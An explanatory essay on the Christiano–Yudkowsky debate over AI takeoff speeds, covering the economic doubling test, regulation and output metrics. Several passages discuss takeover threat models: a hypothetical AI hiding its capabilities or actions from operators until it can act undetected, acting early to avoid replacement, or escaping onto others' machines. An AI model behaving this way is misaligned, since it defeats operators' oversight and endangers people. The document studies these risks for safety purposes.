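# Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and Yudkowsky's 2021 line-by-line rebuttal

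## The two texts and how the exchange came about

The AI researcher Paul Christiano published the essay *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. It discusses whether advanced artificial intelligence will arrive as a breakthrough inside one small group or as a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. Christiano thought the acceleration more likely. On 14 September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had defended the breakthrough view for more than a decade, objected to the essay passage by passage in an online chat. Christiano joined that night, and they argued for about two hours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published the log on 22 November 2021.

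Takeoff, in this debate, is the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at practically all of that work. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next. People in the debate call it "foom" when it happens very rapidly.

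Christiano calls a takeoff slow if weaker AI has already transformed the economy before the most powerful systems exist, and fast if the decisive system arrives before any such transformation. He turned the definition of slow takeoff into a test based on how quickly world output doubles. A slow takeoff need not come late, and it would hardly feel slow to anyone living through it. Christiano expected it to last only a few years and warned that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared in advance.

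Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that superintelligence would remake the world, and both expect AI to speed up its own development, perhaps explosively. They disagree about whether AI that falls somewhat short of superintelligence will already have changed nearly everything, or whether the world will look fairly ordinary until superintelligence appears.

Christiano expects the economy to pass through something like 30% growth a year on its way from today's 3% to anything like 3000%. Yudkowsky's central expectation is that growth stays near 5% until an AI kills everybody within seconds and turns the world into paperclips, his stock example of a worthless outcome. Behind this lies a disagreement about where the technology stands. As MIRI summarises the exchange in its index to the series, Christiano holds that people essentially have AGI technology already, GPT-3 being an example, and need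 only scale it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky holds that nobody yet knows how to build AGI, and that it will probably take people by surprise when somebody finds out. (The summary comes from Yudkowsky's own institute, and Christiano might have put his half less baldly.)

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, explained why takeoff speed matters for AI safety work. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the danger is at its worst. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to get involved. But no single actor has much control, because the outcome depends on the usual political and economic competition among many parties. In a fast takeoff there is little warning, so researchers must have their safety methods ready beforehand, without trial and error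 on the dangerous system itself. Whoever builds the first such system then controls the whole process, for better or worse. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should therefore put relatively more effort into influencing governments and companies, and someone who expects a fast one should put more into getting the technical details right ahead of time.

### The authors and the debate of 2008

Christiano took a PhD in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and then worked at OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT language models. He researched alignment there, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Christiano sounded worried but not despairing. He put the chance of a good outcome above one in three even if researchers never found a principled solution and their improvised ones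 failed too, because people might then show restraint in how they used AI. According to an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he left OpenAI in 2021 and began setting up his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which works on the same problem, and by September 2021 he was far gloomier than Christiano. MIRI reports that the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him. He thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising research ideas of his own for changing that. He said, deliberately exaggerating, that success would now take a miracle.

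The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky grew out of a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which thousands of blog readers followed, including Alexander. Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades, each a starting point for others, and nobody able to say exactly when it happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AIs, extra computing power and the AIs' own contributions would carry them to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also believed that the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains, which became less plausible as machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano kept the gradualism, dropped the uploads, and added arguments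 of his own. He was never as sure of gradualism as his role in the dispute suggests, and told Alexander that he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

### The essay

Christiano begins by clarifying that he thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, and that his claim is about the path leading up to it. He then states his economic test, gives a short argument for his own view, and spends most of the essay explaining why he finds other people's arguments for a fast takeoff weak.

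Yudkowsky commented under thirteen of the essay's headings. In order, with Christiano's point under each, they are:

1. "Slower takeoff means faster progress": the dispute is about the time before superintelligence, and in a slow takeoff AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner.
2. "Operationalizing slow takeoff": the test, in terms of the growth of world output.
3. "The basic argument": a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and it would transform the world almost as much.
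4. "Humans vs. chimps": evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, so the gulf between them and humans is poor evidence about AI.
5. "AGI will be a side-effect": people will see AGI coming and will invest heavily in it.
6. "Finding the secret sauce": technologies have seldom waited on one missing insight, and there is no special reason to expect it of AGI.
7. "Universality thresholds": if the ability to keep learning without limit is so useful, designers will build it in as early as they can, while their systems are still weak in other ways.
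8. "'Understanding' is discontinuous": perhaps a grasp of the world clicks into place all at once, but Christiano does not yet understand this argument and is unsure whether there is anything in it.
9. "Deployment lag": current AI is slow to put to use and powerful AI will be quick, with AI of intermediate speed in between.
10. "Recursive self-improvement": AI that is mediocre at improving itself will precede AI that is great at it.
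11. "Train vs. test": before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one.
12. "Discontinuities at 100% automation": by the time humans leave a process altogether they will be adding only modestly to its output, so their departure removes no sharp bottleneck.
13. "The weight of evidence": each of the arguments for a fast takeoff is compatible with continuous acceleration, so even together they do not undermine it.

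The fourth through twelfth headings name arguments that Christiano is answering. For instance, the heading about AGI being a side-effect of other work names a view that he rejects in that section.

Yudkowsky's most general complaint is about this arrangement. He says one could also write an essay that took fast takeoff as the default and showed one by one that the arguments for slow takeoff might fail. He is right that rebutting objections proves little unless the default is already well supported. Christiano's case therefore depends heavily on the third heading, where he gives his positive reasons in a few sentences.

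In a shorter companion post to the essay, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him and that he did not feel he understood their view. In the discussion that followed, he said he had written the essay partly to draw out a case for fast takeoff that made sense to him, and that one obstacle was how widely people's reasons for believing in it seemed to differ.

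He also pointed readers to the research group AI Impacts, which had studied the same question through the history of technology. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group counts an advance as a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict, and measures the size of the jump in years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely around AGI than for technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare. It still called the question open, because many thoughtful people disagreed.

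### The rebuttal

Yudkowsky responded to *Takeoff speeds* three and a half years after Christiano published it. In September 2021 he was having a series of long chat conversations with other researchers. He debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, from 5 to 12 September, and on the 14th they discussed how AI systems gain capabilities. Ngo had at some point asked him to respond to the essay, and at 16:52 that day Yudkowsky wrote that he might try "liveblogging" it.

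Yudkowsky posted his first comment five minutes later. By 17:22 he had reached the basic argument, and he posted the next comment, on chimpanzees, at 18:38. He dealt with the last two headings together at 21:31. Christiano's first message came at 22:15, and they stopped at about 00:15 because both needed sleep. Yudkowsky added a longer reflection at 17:25 on 15 September, and the two continued arguing in conversations from 20 September. Rob Bensinger lightly edited the logs and posted them that autumn. MIRI describes the transcripts as deliberately "highly unedited and raw".

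Yudkowsky wrote his commentary quickly, quoting a few sentences, reacting, and moving on. The length of a reaction therefore shows how much a passage provoked him and is a poor guide to how much it matters to Christiano's case. He spends pages on the chimpanzee section but only one sentence on the section about full automation, calling it not very relevant to his worldview and a poor description of how horses gave way to cars. He repeats himself, and he argues with an invented, slow-witted opponent called Simplicio. He also leaves in confusion that an author revising a draft would have resolved. Of one passage on universal AI, he admits that he has no idea why Christiano is making the argument, and that he could not state Christiano's view well enough to pass for someone who held it. But the reader can see which steps he immediately found invalid, which a more diplomatic article might have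 made less clear.

Yudkowsky also uses evidence that Christiano could not have considered in February 2018. He cites GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020; Codex, OpenAI's program for writing computer code, which was only weeks old at the time of the rebuttal; AlphaFold 2, with which DeepMind had startled biologists by predicting the shapes of proteins; and the world's handling of Covid-19. All of this is legitimate evidence about takeoff, but when Yudkowsky faults the essay for repeating ideas that events have refuted, some of those events came after it.

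Yudkowsky calls the essay a filibuster and compares its readers to people under hypnosis who keep nodding along to arguments of Hanson's kind. Near the end he concedes that he has not written in the calm style appropriate to such arguments, and explains that he is tired and has lost much of his hope: "What's left is despair that can be given voice." He did not expect a politer reply to help, because he had already written much longer essays against Hanson's arguments and thought they had changed too few minds. Some of the irritation carried over into the live conversation. At one point Christiano said he could not tell whether Yudkowsky failed to understand him, was not trying to, or understood perfectly well and was being annoying for effect.

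Christiano opened by disputing Yudkowsky's record rather than answering the objections in turn. He said that so far as Yudkowsky's views had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, they had been more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on 2025. The two spent most of the next two hours looking for a prediction on which they clearly differed. As a result, the log contains no direct reply to several of the objections, and readers have to infer Christiano's answer from the essay or from remarks he made while looking for a bet.

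The conversation changed what Yudkowsky was arguing against. He opened the reflection of 15 September by wondering whether he now understood Christiano's main thesis better. He then attacked the assumption that by the time anyone can build AGI, nobody will have overlooked a profitable route to it, which he had barely touched the day before. His tone is calmer than in the live commentary, and he engages more closely with what Christiano believes.

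## What slow takeoff claims, and the economic test for it

### Why a slower takeoff could mean faster progress

Christiano's essay opens with the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He means that AI is further along in the years before superintelligence if takeoff is slow than if it is fast. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way. In a fast takeoff, AI in 2037 does some useful things while the economy grows at about its usual rate. In a slow takeoff, AI is already remaking whole industries in 2037.

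Christiano illustrated the contrast with growth rates of 3%, 30% and 3000% a year. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in a little over 23 years. At 30% it doubles in two to three years, and at 3000%, which multiplies output by 31 in a single year, it doubles about every ten weeks. Even the middle stage, at 30%, would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calls it "explosive growth" in a report on whether it might occur this century.

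The log by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) opens with Yudkowsky calling this framing disingenuous because it treats the arrival date of superintelligence as fixed, when that date depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence late, so they expect AI's large effects later than he does, even if those effects come early relative to superintelligence. On a single calendar, he says, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast curve peaks, climbs gently, and peaks later.

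Christiano and Yudkowsky are each right, but about different comparisons. Christiano's heading is true if the date of superintelligence is held fixed and only the path towards it changes. Yudkowsky is describing people's actual forecasts, in which a more gradual path tends to go with a later date. But a gradual takeoff need not come late, and there is some reason to expect it to come sooner. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, weakly expects the smooth path to be quicker on average, because people would use AI to build more AI all along, whereas in a sharp takeoff they would do so seriously only towards the end.

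Raemon mainly objects to the term "slow takeoff", which he long took to mean a takeoff that takes more calendar time. He thinks the misunderstanding arose partly because Christiano, who popularised the term, expected both a smooth takeoff and a late one. He fears that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that they have plenty of time, and he would prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One reader replied that he naturally took "fast" to describe the slope of the curve, which seems to support Raemon's complaint. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the words in another way in *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The few years that Christiano expects would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

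Yudkowsky also rejects Christiano's description of the fast view, in which growth jumps from 3% straight to 3000%. A growth rate of 3000% suggests an economy that is still running but much faster, whereas Yudkowsky expects no people to be left to run one. Both versions skip the 30% stage, but the difference affects how to read Christiano's economic test, which requires a year in which world output doubles.

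### The doubling test

Christiano's test is whether world output (the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year) doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He predicts that it will, and that an eight-year doubling will come before the first two-year doubling. "Complete" means that the four-year doubling is over by the time the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise, any one-year doubling would pass the test by falling inside a four-year interval.

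If output grows at a steady annual rate *g*, it doubles in *n* years when (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2. Doubling in eight years therefore takes growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. In 2022 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* put the world economy's doubling time at about 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year. Christiano's figure of 3% for current growth is close to that. Yudkowsky's 5%, which he gave from memory, is high for a long-run average. A four-year doubling thus needs nearly seven times the usual growth rate for four years, and nothing like that had happened by October 2026. An ordinary boom or rebound could not produce it, which is an advantage over the bet on a single year of 10% growth that the two men also discussed.

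Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good barometer for the other effects of powerful AI, including military advantages, not because he cared about it most. He expected AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% to arrive before AI that could double output in a year, probably by some years rather than months or decades.

Christiano also drew on history, and his blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, after which growth slowed and they took 20 years or more. Growth had accelerated enormously, but no doubling took much less than a third as long as the one before it. He guessed that the acceleration would eventually resume, with doublings of perhaps 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though he had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.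 Such a series would easily pass the test. A commenter objected that the trend might already have ended for good, because world growth had fallen from around 6% a year in 1965 to about 3.5%, even though output had doubled three times in between. Earlier in history, three doublings had nearly always brought faster growth.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many, which would break the general form of Christiano's rule. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse. So a fast takeoff by Christiano's test would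 have no parallel in the last 5,000 years. But the older exception coincides with the beginning of agriculture, and someone who expects AI to be as large a change as agriculture could take it as the relevant precedent.

Yudkowsky accepted the test as a statement of their disagreement. He said he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days could count as that one-year doubling. He called this "massively overdetermined", meaning that he saw many separate reasons for it, each sufficient. He thought world output tends to return to its trend whatever people do, so it should stay on trend until an AGI builds something, such as molecular machinery, that takes the world off the trend with nothing to push it back.

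### How smooth progress can fail the test

The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily without output accelerating steadily, in which case the test would not come out as Christiano expects. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. If the AI part grows much faster but starts very small, it barely affects total output until shortly before it overtakes the rest. The economic statistics would then change suddenly even though the technology had improved gradually.

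In a reply to the post, one commenter turned this into a simple model. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, since he treats the test as his own proposal and says he used to give a fast takeoff a 30% chance, close to the one in three that Christiano gave Alexander. The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. The test then depends on how quickly AI output grows, and the commenter puts the dividing line at roughly a tripling every year.

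The table shows this calculation for human output that grows at 3% a year and equals 100 when the first one-year doubling begins.

| Time | Human output | Total if AI output triples yearly | Growth over the year | Total if AI output grows tenfold yearly | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 89 | 90 | | 89 | |
| 3 years before | 92 | 95 | 6% | 92 | 3% |
| 2 years before | 94 | 105 | 10% | 94 | 3% |
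| 1 year before | 97 | 129 | 23% | 98 | 4% |
| One-year doubling begins | 100 | 197 | 52% | 112 | 14% |
| 1 year after | 103 | 394 | 100% | 224 | 100% |

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces about 97% as much as humans do. Taking human output at that point as 100, AI output has grown from almost nothing to 97 over the previous four years, while human output has grown a little. Total output has risen from 90 to 197, which is more than a doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only 12% as much as humans. Total output has then grown by just 26% over the previous four years, so no four-year doubling comes first. On these assumptions, the threshold between the two outcomes is AI output growth of about 3.2-fold a year. In both cases AI output follows a smooth exponential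 curve, with no breakthrough.

The prediction about eight-year and two-year doublings is harder to satisfy. In the tripling case, a two-year doubling begins when AI output is about 13% of human output, and total output has grown by only 44% over the preceding eight years. This economy passes the four-year test but fails the eight-year one. In this model, no constant growth rate for AI output can satisfy both tests and still produce a one-year doubling. For Christiano's whole sequence to happen, AI output would have to grow moderately at first and then faster and faster, or weak AI would have to have some effect that the model misses by simply adding AI output to human output.

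The reply suggests that addition mainly leaves out complementarity, meaning that humans and AI working together may produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, as a programmer with a good coding assistant does. Even modest complementarity would slow the takeoff considerably, because weak AI would raise output well before it could replace anyone. AI can handle short tasks before long ones, and the writer gave perhaps a 30% chance that the complementarity this creates would be enough by itself to make the takeoff clearly slow. He also expected shortages of computers and other capital to hold AI back, and noted that part of AI's recent growth came from a rise in investment that would be hard to sustain once companies were already spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. On the other hand, much of the early AI labour might go into AI research, where it would speed up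 later progress before it added much to the rest of the economy. Another commenter thought complementarity was small enough to ignore, but said he would expect a slow takeoff if he changed his mind.

Overall, the writer now put the chance of a fast takeoff, as the test defines it, at 40% to 50%, up from 30%, but nearly all of that probability lay in worlds close to the boundary. His probability for the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky has in mind had continued to fall and was below 10%, depending on the definition. If the reply is Christiano's, he had come to think his own test was about as likely as not to go against him, even as he grew more confident in the view it was meant to represent.

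Alexander illustrates how even a yearly tripling can look sudden. In his example, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. An AI with a third of the capability is worth almost nothing in this example, whereas the additive model credits it with a third of the output. We can therefore conclude little from how steadily AI improves unless we also know how much a weaker AI can do.

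The test's result also depends on when AI transforms the economy, which has little to do with how smoothly the technology improves. If AI were going to start doubling world output within a single year from the beginning of 2031, the four-year doubling would have to start by the beginning of 2027. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years should therefore expect a fast takeoff by this definition, however gradually the technology improves. The reply makes a related point. Its writer found it easy to picture AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before superintelligence, and suspected that people who could not picture it were imagining a transformation in the 2020s, when he thought the 2030s more likely.

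### Deployment lag and regulation

One argument for a fast takeoff starts from the fact that new technology takes time to spread. If weak AI takes years to put to use and powerful AI can be put to use almost at once, powerful AI may arrive before weak AI has had its full effect. Christiano answers that AI that can be put to use at an intermediate speed will arrive in between, and so will its effects.

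Yudkowsky replies that most of the delay comes from regulators, companies' reluctance to change, and what he calls "bureaucratic sclerosis", rather than from the quality of the technology. He says people can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. He argues that governments could double output by opening their borders and letting people build houses, but they forbid both, and he expects them to forbid AIs to build houses too. Flawless machine translation might well arrive years before AGI, but language is only one of the barriers to trade and migration, and the legal ones would remain. An AI powerful enough to kill everybody, however, would not need approval from regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to act.

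In the live conversation, Yudkowsky made this into a general claim about the economy. Modern economies, he said, reject improvements that rest on a little cleverness and reward only cleverness great enough to get around the authorities. He argued that a version of e-gold, an early digital currency, that worked 10% better would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal, and that the thing to invent was Bitcoin. He said that in aircraft, medical technology and housing, the main costs were regulatory or the activity was effectively banned, and asked where a general AI revolution could find room "short of the AI being literally revolutionary enough to overthrow governments".

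Christiano named factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and everything else that goes into a data centre. He added that "factories" is one word for a thousand different things. He thought it reasonable that some jurisdictions would refuse to build, but improbable that the whole world would. He also didn't think wide adoption had to involve many people. He said Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and companies like it would make up 10% or 20%.

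Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the appeal to other jurisdictions. He pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes, more uniformly than they could if they tried to coordinate. If the world lasted until 2035, he could perhaps see deep learning becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. Computers became that common without doubling world output in four years, so this would fall far short of Christiano's prediction.

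Yudkowsky's examples are mostly things that a regulator must approve before the public can buy or live in them, while Christiano's are mostly equipment that firms sell to other firms. If regulation froze half of world output, the other half, made up of goods like Christiano's, would have to triple in four years for the total to double, which means growing about 32% a year. If it froze four fifths, the remaining fifth would have to grow sixfold, or about 57% a year. Similarly, a few permissive countries could bring about a four-year doubling while the rest of the world stood still, but only by growing far faster than any large economy ever has. Christiano's answer therefore shows that regulation need not prevent a slow takeoff, but it doesn't settle whether the permissive part of the world would be large enough.

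Self-driving cars became a small test case. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy one. In the log, Yudkowsky suggests that the company whose AI ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that everyone would be dead a few years before regulators approved it. Christiano thought it very likely that self-driving cars would already be in wide use by then, so the question would be whether their makers could add the improvements to cars already on the road. Yudkowsky attributed this disagreement to their different expectations about timing. When asked to picture a world without AGI ten years later, he included self-driving cars, because ten years is long enough for many countries to approve them. His argument from regulation is therefore strongest if AGI comes soon, since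 a longer wait gives regulators time to approve more of the earlier technology.

Christiano also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. Regulation could therefore cause the jump that he does not expect from the technology itself.

### A world already in upheaval

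The test matters to people who work on AI safety mainly because Christiano infers from it what the world will be like when the most powerful AI arrives. If output is already doubling every few years before then, the world will be in turmoil and most people will probably be alarmed. He wrote that he was imagining strategies for such a world, while other people were imagining them for a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

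Yudkowsky answered with the example of Covid-19. In one sense the world had been freaking out about the pandemic for a year and a half, yet it let the Food and Drug Administration carry on at its leisurely pace and was not scrambling to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of what they needed. He thought effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, would have done many things at once that politicians never discussed. He suspected that the essay reflected a pleasant fantasy in which a great event proves one's own group right and all its favourite policies are suddenly up for consideration.

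He added that this was not an argument about takeoff speed, and he was right. Christiano claimed only that the upheaval would come first, and Covid shows that an upheaval can be obvious to everyone and still not bring the response that a particular group of worried people would like. But the example does weaken the case for optimism about slow takeoff. Early warning is useful to the extent that people act well on it, and Yudkowsky thought the most recent large test of that, as of 2021, had gone badly. Christiano had also warned that people could easily mishandle a slow takeoff if they did not prepare, so the two are closer on this point than Yudkowsky's tone suggests.

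### Whether output measures the right thing

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study of doublings, agrees that takeoff speed matters but doesn't think output is a good way to measure it. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people who want to reduce the danger from AI should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to affect the outcome. Advances in AI would cause both economic acceleration and the point of no return, but the two might result from different advances, and each would have its own delay. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims they will happen at about the same time.

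He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. The skills needed to win at politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to accelerate a whole economy. An AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to steer a political faction from behind the scenes. Rival powers might hoard their best AI instead of selling it. And at first, a hostile AI would only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the small group of people warning about it.

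Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and it was already fairly clear whose influence would spread around the world. Yet world output was still roughly on its trend since antiquity, and growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Christiano had once compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution sped up ten to a hundred times. On Kokotajlo's reading of history, that comparison suggests a great deal would be settled before growth accelerated. He warns against leaning on the analogy too heavily, and it is a loose one, but it does show that a lasting shift in power can come before a boom.

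The figures could also lag if an AI hid its ability, a possibility Alexander describes in his account of Yudkowsky's position. Suppose an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI believes it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to hide its ability for a year. Economists would see less growth during that year than the technology could deliver, and then the hidden ability would appear all at once.

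Even without deception, measured output depends on prices. Suppose AI makes half of the goods people buy almost free and leaves the cost of the other half unchanged. The same spending then buys about twice as much as before, whether the first half became a hundred or ten thousand times cheaper, so a vast further advance in AI would barely change the total. A similar difficulty arises in the reply probably written by Christiano, which concludes that takeoff may well be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how one values AI research relative to other intellectual work.

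Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer or at least different. These include smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one, many different AI systems rather than copies of one, widespread alarm, several projects sharing the lead, and a world that has already become strange. He describes two scenarios in which judging by these conditions gives a different result from the doubling test.

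In one scenario, new technology takes years to affect output. Weak AI is very profitable, everyone is alarmed, small failures have given plenty of warning and many projects are competing, so the takeoff is slow in every respect that Kokotajlo cares about. But an AGI neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions have spread, and growth then goes from 3% to 300% without a stage at 30%. By the doubling test, this is a fast takeoff. In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres, joins forces with a leading company and builds a human-level AGI by making existing designs larger. The AGI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to outmanoeuvre anyone who might stop it. Growth then accelerates only gradually, because computers are scarce and some restrictions on the AGI remain.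 A four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling, so this takeoff is slow by the test, although the decisive moment came with little warning. Kokotajlo isn't forecasting either scenario. He expects the test to agree with his conditions more often than not, but thinks the correlation is probably not very strong.

The researcher Tom Davidson avoids some of these problems by measuring what AI can do instead of its effect on the economy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the global economy to AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% that it takes less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten, and he stresses that these numbers are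 not robust. Regulation that keeps AI out of hospitals does not affect this measure. The drawback is that governments publish output figures every year, but no statistical office counts the tasks that AI could do, so two observers might never agree on when AI had passed the 20% mark.

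## The basic argument: a slightly worse AI comes first and does almost as much

Christiano's positive case for a slow takeoff has two premises. The first is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both are true, the transformation starts before the incredibly intelligent AI exists.

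The premise that a precursor comes first is hard to deny. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander presents it as common sense that if someone can build a cool thing now, someone could probably have built a slightly less cool version a little earlier. Yudkowsky accepts the premise too. In his logged discussion with Christiano, he guarantees that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. He adds that one could already say this of GPT-3, but that it was not transforming society.

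The premise about impact is much stronger, and Yudkowsky calls it "a massively invalid reasoning step". He points out that the slightly worse AI's results may not even persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. In that case the precursor would have existed, as Christiano predicted, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory would have noticed it.

The argument also leaves open how much earlier the slightly worse AI arrives. Yudkowsky says there was an almost-critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. An hour's lead satisfies the argument as worded but doesn't help meet Christiano's economic test, which needs a four-year doubling. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, which is continuous, in that any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but is still too steep to ski down safely.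 For a slow takeoff, Christiano needs the slightly worse AI to arrive years earlier and have most of the impact.

### Three ways a precursor can fall short

Yudkowsky first objects that a system can have most of a later system's technology without having most of its capability. It might contain 19 of the 20 critical insights behind the later system without having 95% of its intelligence. How much of the technology a system has also depends on what one counts. If multiplying matrices and training on Google's AI chips count, then AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, added very little to what existed before, but it still broke the trend in how well programs played. He makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which have nearly all of our brain technology but far less than a tenth of our impact.

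Second, the world contains thresholds, where a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what happens. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that wants to do something its operators would stop, and acts only once it can hide everything it does. Perhaps only two hours earlier, there was an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions. Yudkowsky expects this earlier AI to do nothing, rather than 95% of the damage, because it doesn't want its operators to catch it.

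The ability to hide can improve smoothly here and still produce a jump, because the AI chooses between acting and waiting. Suppose a plan takes twenty actions, and the operators will shut the AI down if they notice any one of them. If the AI has a 95% chance of hiding each action, it gets through the whole plan about 36% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. An AI that wants odds better than nine in ten will do nothing at the first two levels and carry out the plan at the third. (Yudkowsky's own 95% is a share of meaning and not a probability, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.)

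The example assumes that the AI loses little by waiting. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon with a system that wants something else may do better by acting now, even with a poor chance of success. An AI might also overestimate how well it can hide. In either case, operators would see some clumsy attempts before a successful one. Yudkowsky does expect warning signs of a kind. Before the AI that plans around its operators, he expects a weaker one that partly understands its situation and avoids some of the things they would object to. He thinks the operators will probably be pleased that it knows what they consider bad. If they instead recognise the danger and stop, he expects that they will fail to align the AI and that they or somebody else will go ahead anyway.

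Even if Yudkowsky is right about concealment, the example shows a jump in harm more than in usefulness. An AI that is waiting for a chance to act has reason to behave well, and in the meantime its operators can rent it out to businesses across the economy. Concealment would prevent the slow takeoff Christiano describes only if the AI also hid how capable it was, or if something else kept people from using it widely.

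Yudkowsky gives a parallel example in which the humans wait. Their AI can design microscopic factories, but not ones good enough for the single feat that would let them make the world safe. Demonstrating the AI would attract unwelcome attention and still not save the world, so they keep quiet. He also points to the attacks of 11 September 2001, noting that no news story a tenth as big had appeared a year earlier. Even if there was a smaller attack with a small plane, he says, the world's response to the two was plainly discontinuous.

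The third objection is that self-improvement may amplify a small difference. Yudkowsky imagines a precursor at DeepMind that helps with a dozen experiments and tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. Its developers then set the next generation to work on itself. It builds a better version, its excited developers give it ten times the computing power, and it ends up as a superintelligence running secretly on other people's machines. In this scenario, two generations with nearly the same design have very different effects on the world. Christiano thinks self-improvement would itself start out mediocre.

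Yudkowsky warns readers that this story is not his forecast, and that finding a flaw in it would not refute him. He offers it as a possible case in which a precursor with 95% of the code exists but a precursor with 95% of the impact does not. One such case is enough to show that the first does not guarantee the second. But Christiano claimed only that a slightly worse AI will *probably* come first, and he presumably meant the rest of the argument to be probabilistic too. To refute it, Yudkowsky would have to show that cases like his are likely, not just possible.

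### From technology to cognition to impact

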